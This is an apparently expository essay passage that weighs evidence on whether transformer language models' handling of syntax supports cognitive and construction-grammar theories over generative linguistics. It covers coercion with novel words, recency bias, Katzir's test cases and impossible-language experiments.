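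The most direct test of coercion with new words is by Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. They used a milder kind of coercion than the sneeze example, in which a container stands for its contents, as in "I drank the bottle". A few sentences first introduced a made-up word, such as "glempkit" for something people rinse and cork. The model then chose between "Then he sipped the glempkit" and a sentence in which a substance stood for its container. People preferred the glempkit type in 94 per cent of cases, Qwen3-32B in 85 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 75 per cent. Models can therefore extend a construction to a new word, though less reliably than people do.

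Bonial and colleagues found a larger difference between models and people in the wordings they avoid. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat is asleep", but not "the asleep cat". Goldberg's explanation is that speakers keep hearing other wordings where "the asleep cat" would have worked, and conclude that it is not an option. People partly extend this avoidance to new words. In an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, they put made-up adjectives resembling "asleep" before the noun 62 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for other made-up adjectives. GPT-5.4 avoided "the asleep cat" as people do, but slightly reversed the pattern for made-up words, putting those resembling "asleep" before the noun 75 per cent of the time and the others 65 per cent. The models could sort the made-up words into the two classes almost perfectly when asked directly, but did not apply the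 distinction when using the words.

The comparison is imperfect, because the people produced sentences while the models chose between them. Still, Bonial and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap: predicting the next word gives no direct signal about the wordings that speakers pass over. This matters for Hill's idea of syntax as expectation, because many cognitive linguists think people learn from what they don't hear as well as from what they do, and this evidence suggests that models learn mainly from the wordings that appear in their training text.

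### Phrases inside phrases

Generative linguists have a different objection. Chris Dyer, a colleague of Hill's at DeepMind, argued in a 2022 talk that people process language as phrases inside phrases, whereas a transformer receives a string of words, and that children start with strong learning biases specific to language. Dyer and his colleagues built "transformer grammars", which push the network towards hierarchical representations. These models made better syntactic judgements but were worse at other parts of predicting text. The result is awkward for Dyer because building in hierarchy made the models worse in some respects, as Hill would have expected, but it is also awkward for Hill because it means that a network's success at predicting text is a poor measure of its syntax.

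*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) showed that this syntax could be fragile. It tested GPT-2 models on sentences with one subject and verb nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man holds are", where "man" must agree with "holds" and "keys" with "are". The models chose the right inner verb almost every time. But when three words, such as "near the cabinet", were added between "man" and "holds", the models fell below chance on the inner verb if its subject was singular and the nouns around it were plural. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, which was further from its subject, so distance alone cannot explain the failure. People also find the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance in an earlier experiment.

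Those were small models by today's standards. According to Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, Beguš and colleagues showed in 2025 that commercial models can draw accurate syntactic trees for some challenging sentences. A syntactic tree is a diagram of which phrases are inside which others, so the result shows that a network without hierarchy in its design can learn to describe hierarchy. Futrell was cautious about what this proves, because asking a model about grammar tests its knowledge of linguistics, and its explanation may not match how it processes a sentence.

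Hill put more weight on studies of models' internal representations. Diego-Simón and colleagues found regular geometric relations between the representations of grammatically linked words. A program can use these relations to recover an imperfect but clearly hierarchical analysis of a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues found a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a plural subject. Adding it could change the form of the verb the model produced, and the same direction worked in other languages. These results support Hill's claim that transformers infer syntax from text. They also suggest that some of this syntax is the structure generative linguists had described, which his attack on trained intuition gave no reason to expect.

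### Why no preference for nearby words?

Hill's other puzzle concerned the distance between words. Linguists say two words have a dependency when one bears on the other, as with "banana" and "yellow" in "The banana is yellow". These words are two places apart, and adding seven "very"s before "yellow" would put them nine apart. Hill wrote in *The Bittersweet Lesson* that across many languages the most common distance between dependent words is one and the median is one or two.

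Recurrent networks suit this pattern because they have an inductive bias, or built-in tendency, to learn links between nearby words more easily than links between distant ones. Hill says that transformers have no bias towards nearby words. Recurrent networks therefore seem to have the right bias for language, yet transformers perform better.

Hill answered that short dependencies are so frequent that almost any network will learn them from enough text, so a bias towards them gains little. A bias towards near words also makes long dependencies harder to learn, and these are already hard because they are rare. He concluded that, where data are plentiful, designers should think about rare phenomena and leave the common ones to training.

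Hill illustrated the performance gap with "90% plays 85%" and assumed that much of it came from the rare long cases. These figures are rough and don't come from an experiment. If one test item in ten depended on a long link, and the two networks did equally well on the rest, the transformer would need a 50-point lead on the long items to be five points ahead overall. That is possible, but showing it would require a test that scores short and long items separately.

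The essay's title is a response to Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that building in knowledge of a subject can be counterproductive and that researchers should rely on scale, learning and search. Hill found this agreeable because he saw self-attention as a form of search. He considered it both an inductive bias that worked and "a beautiful reflection of the way language works". This is in some tension with the note, where he treats the transformer's resemblance to language as evidence for a linguistic theory. If self-attention succeeds because it is a good general method of search, its success is weaker evidence about language in particular.

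Hill's premise that transformers have no bias towards nearby words also needs qualifying. Most transformers receive information about position, and in the original sine-wave scheme neighbouring positions get similar numbers, which makes it easy for the network to tell near words from far ones. Hill conceded in a footnote that his claim assumed no such "funky tricks", but added that transformers had often done well without them. Even without them, a causal mask provides some information about order, since the network processes the first word using that word alone and the tenth using all ten words so far. But Futrell supports Hill on the main point. He attributes language models' preference for nearby words to the task of predicting the next word, not to the transformer's design.

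### Memory that fades

The other half of Hill's answer, that a bias towards near words harms distant ones, depends on how designers build the bias. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tested a method called ALiBi. It lowers each attention score by the distance between the words times a fixed number m, so that before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, each is multiplied by exp(−m × distance). Every head in a layer has its own m. For Hill's two banana sentences, counting each word as one step, the four heads in Clark and colleagues' model would keep these shares of the weight that "yellow" gives to "banana":

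| m | "banana" 2 words back | "banana" 9 words back |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 1/16 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 1/64 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 1/256 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The first attention head gives almost no attention to the distant word "banana", while distance barely changes the attention the last head gives it. A network can therefore favour nearby words in some heads and still follow long dependencies in others, a possibility that Hill's argument leaves out.

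Clark and colleagues tested whether such a bias makes a model more like a human reader. People generally spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so the researchers compared a small transformer's predictions with reading times from six collections of texts. Adding ALiBi to a model that had already been trained made its predictions fit the reading times less well. A model trained with ALiBi from the start fit them better than a model without the bias.

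Thamma and Heilbron (2025) also studied learning in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. People forget the exact words of a sentence within moments, and some psychologists think this helps children learn by making them concentrate on nearby patterns and store abstractions. Thamma and Heilbron trained small GPT-2-style models in which attention to earlier words faded with distance. At first the fading made the models worse. They even misspelled words, because the fading affected fragments of the same word. The models improved when the researchers left the most recent three to seven words intact, roughly as human short-term memory does. Their scores on a grammar test rose by 1.04 percentage points after training on 10 million words and by 2.30 points after 100 million, and they did not get significantly worse at any type of grammatical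 pattern in the test.

These gains are small, and Thamma and Heilbron expect them to shrink in commercial models, which receive billions or trillions of words and can learn from them that most dependencies are short. This fits Hill's answer, which he limited to cases with enough data. But a built-in preference for recent words did help at ten million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. Hill's answer therefore explains why transformers succeed in industry better than it explains how a child learns from so much less data.

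However, the models with fading memory predicted human reading times less well than models with perfect memory, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues had found with ALiBi. Thamma and Heilbron think the difference in results probably comes from the difference in method. ALiBi gives each attention head its own rate of fading, and some heads reach much further back than human working memory does. Thamma and Heilbron's models used a single rate, chosen to resemble human working memory.

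## Does success at language support a theory of language?

Hill's note relies less on comparisons with human readers than on a broader fact, that transformers handle language better than earlier programs did. His argument has three steps:

1. Transformers process language more successfully than rival systems, both other neural networks and programs that manipulate symbols by rule.
2. The parts of a transformer correspond to ideas from cognitive linguistics and construction grammar.
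3. Those ideas therefore deserve more credence than their rivals.

Hill stated his conclusion more cautiously in the abstract, as "circumstantial evidence", than on the last page. There he wrote that if his arguments are correct and people really are impressed by language models, then maybe Rosch, Langacker, Lakoff, Goldberg and others "were right" and many influential people were wrong.

A little probability theory shows how far apart these two conclusions are. Evidence multiplies the odds between two theories by a factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the first theory is true divided by its probability if the second is true:

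new odds = old odds × P(success | cognitive) / P(success | generative)

Suppose a linguist considers only these two theories, gives cognitive linguistics a 20 per cent chance of being true, and thinks the success of transformers is twice as likely if it is true as if the other theory is. This circumstantial evidence would raise the probability of cognitive linguistics to 33 per cent, because the odds would go from 1:4 to 1:2. To raise it to 95 per cent, the success would have to be 76 times as likely. Hill gave no estimate of this ratio, and most of the objections to his argument are reasons to think it is close to 1.

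### The lead over rival systems

Hill's first step is safest where the rivals are programs built from rules. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) recall in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that generative linguists long expected statistical methods to fail. As late as 2015, Everaert and colleagues held that such methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in formal structures. The pessimism was understandable, since in 2011 a leading neural network was still producing sentences such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests were incorporated by the 15th century BE".

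The comparison with other neural networks is harder to interpret. Hill described their history in terms of pretraining, with systems learning more and more from ordinary text and needing less and less training for each task.

| System | What it learned from text | What each task still required |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, about 2008 | Numbers for single words | Training most of the network |
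| SkipThought, 2015 | A network that turns a sentence into one vector | Training a layer, usually a simple one, on top |
| BERT, 2018 | A whole transformer | Training a simple classifier, or adjusting the whole network |
| GPT-2, 2019 | A whole transformer | A written prompt, with no further training |

SkipThought was a recurrent network, and the last two systems are transformers. But Hill noted that BERT was also very large and had learned from more text than models like SkipThought, so this history doesn't show how much of the improvement came from self-attention.

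State-space models, which Futrell and Mahowald count among the recently successful designs, read text in order and compress it into a memory of fixed size, much as recurrent networks do. Several companies have also released hybrids, in which a few attention layers alternate with many layers that work from compressed memory. The hybrids suggest that attention still contributes something, but that a good language model doesn't need it in every layer. All these designs have embeddings and contextual representations, so only the ideas Hill tied to attention heads, such as weighing several readings at once, depend on the transformer's advantage over other designs.

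Language models' success has also been mostly in English. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ármannsson and colleagues describe a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. The best language model, from 2024, was 57 per cent accurate, and almost all the others fell below chance. Icelandic children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic text collection online has about 2.6 billion. A theory of language has to cover Icelandic too, and the evidence from success was much weaker there, though later models may do better.

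### Is the match specific to language?

Transformers also work well on images and proteins, which have no words or constructions. An image model can use self-attention to relate one patch of a picture to another, and a protein model can use it to relate amino acids far apart in the chain. The design may therefore suit language because it suits any data in which distant elements affect one another. That would fit the cognitive linguists' emphasis on general mental abilities, but it would not support Rosch's account of categories or Goldberg's account of sentence patterns. Hill did not discuss this in the note.

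Hill also gave no reason why two systems that succeed at the same task should work alike. Aeroplanes and birds, for example, fly in different ways. Futrell and Mahowald supply a reason, the contravariance principle, which they take from Cao and Yamins. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, can be solved in many ways, but a hard problem imposes many constraints at once. Few solutions satisfy them all, so different systems are likely to arrive at similar ones.

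Vision provides the best example. Engineers built networks to recognise objects in photographs, without trying to imitate the brain. The early layers came to detect edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, and later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in primates. For language, researchers can use the numbers inside models to predict some of the activity in the brain's language areas, though Futrell and Mahowald accept that the evidence is less clear than in vision.

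Philip Resnik, another commentator, doubts that the principle carries over, because language breaks down into very different subproblems. He points out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people process sound, grammar and meaning together more than Resnik suggests, and that a scientist studying dolphins would still learn a great deal from sharks. Their reply is a good defence of studying language models, but Hill's argument also requires the models to process language by the same method as people.

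Shared mistakes would be better evidence of a shared method than shared successes, because there are many ways to go wrong. In 2022, Dasgupta, Hill and colleagues reported that language models, like people, reason better when the logically correct answer is also believable. One task was to judge whether a conclusion followed from two premises, as in "All roses need water; all flowers need water; so all roses are flowers". The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, and both people and models tend to accept arguments of this kind. Like people, models also did better on a well-known card puzzle when its rule described a realistic situation than when the rule was arbitrary.

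The result fits Hill's view that understanding mixes the input with background knowledge. But it doesn't show that the resemblance comes from the transformer's design, because people wrote the training text, and a different kind of network might pick up the same habits from it.

### Competence and performance

Generative linguists have a more basic objection. They distinguish competence, a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says and understands. Performance also depends on memory, attention, habit and other factors. Their theories describe competence, but language models learn from performance.

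A model that reproduces performance may not capture the competence behind it. It probably would if performance were just competence plus a few random slips, but the relation may be much less direct. In a standard generative analysis of "The book that Anna borrowed vanished", the phrase "the book" occurs twice in the underlying structure, the second time silently, as the object of "borrowed". Since nobody pronounces the second copy, a program might predict English very well without representing it, and its engineers would have no reason to change that.

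This objection is most persuasive to people who already accept generative linguistics. Construction grammarians keep their analyses close to the words people say, so they expect a smaller gap between competence and performance. The two sides disagree partly about whether silent copies exist. Generative linguists defend such structures with evidence from child development, comparisons between languages and studies of the brain, and the size of the gap has to be judged from that evidence.

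Hill did not answer the objection directly. He came closest when he expressed distrust of trained linguists' intuitions, which are a main source of evidence about competence. Futrell and Mahowald answer it by pointing out that linguists observe only performance and infer competence from it. Even judging whether a sentence sounds right is a performance. Researchers can likewise infer a network's competence by separating what its internal numbers encode from what it produces.

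### Katzir's test cases

In 2023, Piantadosi, who had written about meaning with Hill, went further than Hill. He argued that models such as GPT-3 are theories of human language, better than any that generative linguistics has produced, and that they refute Chomsky's approach. Katzir replied with a series of tests in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023).

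The first concerns sentences joined by "and". English speakers can say "the book that Anna bought and Ben read", where both verbs lack an object because "the book" serves for both. They can't say "the book that Anna bought and Ben read the newspaper". If one half has a gap, the other half must have one too. GPT-4 preferred a sentence that broke this rule to one that obeyed it, and Katzir and two colleagues had found that four earlier models also failed to follow the rule. Katzir thought children hear too few relevant examples to learn it without a suitable innate bias.

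Another test used the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People struggle with it, but many can work it out given time, which suggests that they have the knowledge but run short of memory. Katzir argued that GPT-3.5 failed because its knowledge was faulty, and that more time would not help it. He gave the same reply to studies in which models and people made similar agreement errors, saying that people often correct theirs on a second reading.

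He also argued that models can't distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical. In one exchange, ChatGPT continued a sentence with the common word "are" when the grammatical choice was "destroys". Finally, he showed ChatGPT strings of letters in which the number of a's matched the number of c's and the number of b's matched the number of d's. It missed the pattern and suggested adding e's.

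Katzir ran these tests in April 2023, and several are now out of date. GPT-4 could already handle most sentences like the one about the mouse. Newer models can do extra computation before they answer, so his claim that extra time doesn't help them no longer holds. Current models solve far harder pattern problems than the one with the letters.

Futrell and Mahowald agree with part of what Katzir said about likelihood and grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2<sup>−49</sup> and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2<sup>−55</sup>. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times more likely because the grammatical one has rarer words. They conclude that a fair test must compare sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". In one such set, GPT-2 preferred the right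 verb every time after plural subjects and 79 per cent of the time after singular ones. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85 per cent of the time.

A study by Ahuja and colleagues is more telling, because it controlled the models' training text. That text never separated a subject from its verb, so a rule that verbs agree with their subject fitted it as well as a rule that verbs agree with the nearest noun. Given "The key to the cabinets", the models still preferred "is", which follows the subject rule that people use.

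Better models do not weaken Katzir's main argument. He wrote that a larger model trained on more text would change nothing, because a model of human learning has to learn what children learn from the amount of language children hear. Hill mentioned data efficiency only in passing, remarking that engineers might not value it enough to notice if recurrent networks had an advantage. Others have replied to Katzir's argument, including Futrell and Mahowald, who note that building grammatical structure into networks lets them learn from somewhat less data but still leaves them far behind children, so innate grammar may not be the main thing the networks lack.

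Andrew Lampinen, a DeepMind researcher whom Hill had mentored, suspects that the text models train on lacks variety. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a standard training collection. Those repetitions add up to more than 3.5 million words, almost a year of a child's experience, but only 61 words of new material. Children also hear tone of voice and see gestures and the scene they share with the speaker. The explanation is plausible and fits Hill's own experiments in simulated worlds, but nobody has yet used it to close the gap between models and children.

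Katzir's other lasting argument is about what languages have in common. No known language has a word like his invented "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. The verb "outnumber" can express this meaning, but words such as "every" and "most" never work that way. To check whether most boys smoke, one only needs to look at boys. Katzir saw no reason why a language model would favour languages with this restriction. Futrell and Mahowald hope to explain shared features by the demands of communication. They cite simulations that derive some common word orders from ease of prediction and interpretation, but this doesn't yet explain why languages lack words like "gleeb".

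### Impossible languages

If transformers could learn any language, their success with English would do little to explain why human languages are as they are. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate this worry with Ptolemy's epicycles, a system of circles moving on circles that could reproduce any planet's path and so didn't explain why the planets move as they do. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull raised the objection in the *New York Times* in 2023, writing that such programs learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. An impossible language is one that no child could acquire naturally, perhaps because its grammar depends on counting words.

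Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues tested this in 2024. They trained GPT-2-style models on English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words of each sentence according to a fixed rule. Another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens (words or pieces of words) from the verb. The models learned real English faster than any of the altered versions.

Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, whose 2020 study started this line of experiments, were not persuaded. They pointed out that one of the two hardest versions was random, so it had no grammar to learn, and the other used a different order for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. The models learned several of the remaining versions almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald replied that all of these were still harder to learn than English. Both descriptions can be true,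 because the disagreement is about how large the difference should be.

Later studies have not settled whether models can tell possible languages from impossible ones. Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that models had trouble with some unnatural languages but little with others, though Xu and colleagues warned that errors in their altered texts might explain part of the difference. Ziv and colleagues found that models learn backward text about as well as forward text, and Luo and colleagues found the same for scientific writing. Bolhuis and colleagues take this as proof that models can't tell the possible from the impossible.

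Backward text is a poor test, though. Reversing a sentence keeps every pair of words the same distance apart and every phrase in one piece. It doesn't change the sentence's total probability either. In "dogs bark", for example, the chance of "dogs" times the chance of "bark" after "dogs" equals the chance of "bark" times the chance of "dogs" before "bark". So a preference for nearby words and compact phrases wouldn't make reversed English harder to learn.

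The human side of the comparison is uncertain too, since nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, German-speaking adults learned real rules of Italian and made-up impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald stress that the adults learned both about equally well and fast, while Bolhuis and colleagues stress that a brain network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules.

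The most useful result for Hill is that transformers have trouble learning rules whose outcome flips with any small change to the input, such as whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A transformer can represent such a rule, but only with very finely tuned weights, which training is unlikely to find. Human languages also avoid these rules. None requires a word to contain an odd number of a certain sound, and people lose track of "not not not not wearing a tie". The transformer's design therefore produces a bias also found in human language, which is the kind of match Hill was looking for. This doesn't favour construction grammar over other theories, but it counts against the claim that transformers learn everything equally well.

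### Which theories gain?

Futrell and Mahowald think language models inform linguistics without replacing it. They reject Piantadosi's framing, in which models compete with linguistic theory, because grammatical concepts such as "subject" remain the simplest way to describe and predict what both people and models do. They also write that models' success does not clearly prove or refute any school of linguistics.

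But they think this success weakens an old argument for strict innate limits on grammar. Generative linguists reasoned that a learner must be unable to consider most grammars, or it would settle on a wrong one that happened to fit the sentences it had heard. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data, yet they often generalise well because training leads them towards simple solutions. Strict innate limits may still exist, but learning does not logically require them.

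Futrell and Mahowald also lean towards Hill's side. They call language models a "proof of concept" for theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and grows out of use. Researchers who believed in the 1980s that neural networks could learn language from patterns of use can now point to one that does, while generative linguists have no comparable success. This is close to the weaker form of Hill's conclusion.

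Some of the strongest dissent comes from linguists who share Hill's sympathies. Bunzeck and colleagues, who work in the usage-based tradition, think that Goldberg and Piantadosi, among others, overstate what language models mean for that tradition. They think children learn what words mean by working out what other people intend, often while both are attending to the same thing. They cite a study of Finnish and Polish verbs in which a computer model learned the "you" form well before the "I" form, because "you" is much more frequent in speech to children. The children learned "I" first, presumably because they wanted to talk about themselves.

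This is a problem for Hill's list of people who were right. Lakoff is best known for arguing that abstract thought grows out of bodily experience, and a text-only model has no body. If the model's success supports the idea that people learn grammar from patterns of use, it should also count somewhat against the idea that language depends on having a body. Hill's remarks about grounding suggest that he saw the limits of text, but he didn't separate the claims that transformers support from those they leave untested or even weaken.

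Success alone can't distinguish these claims, but the way models generalise might. English speakers reject both "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". These are different constructions, but generative linguists explain both by one abstract restriction. Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt report that when researchers gave a model extra training on sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed", it learned the restriction for that construction but lost it for sentences with "easy", which should not happen in a person with one general rule. However, Boguraev and colleagues intervened on models' internal activity and found structure that several such constructions share. Lidz and Howitt object that those constructions look very similar on the surface.
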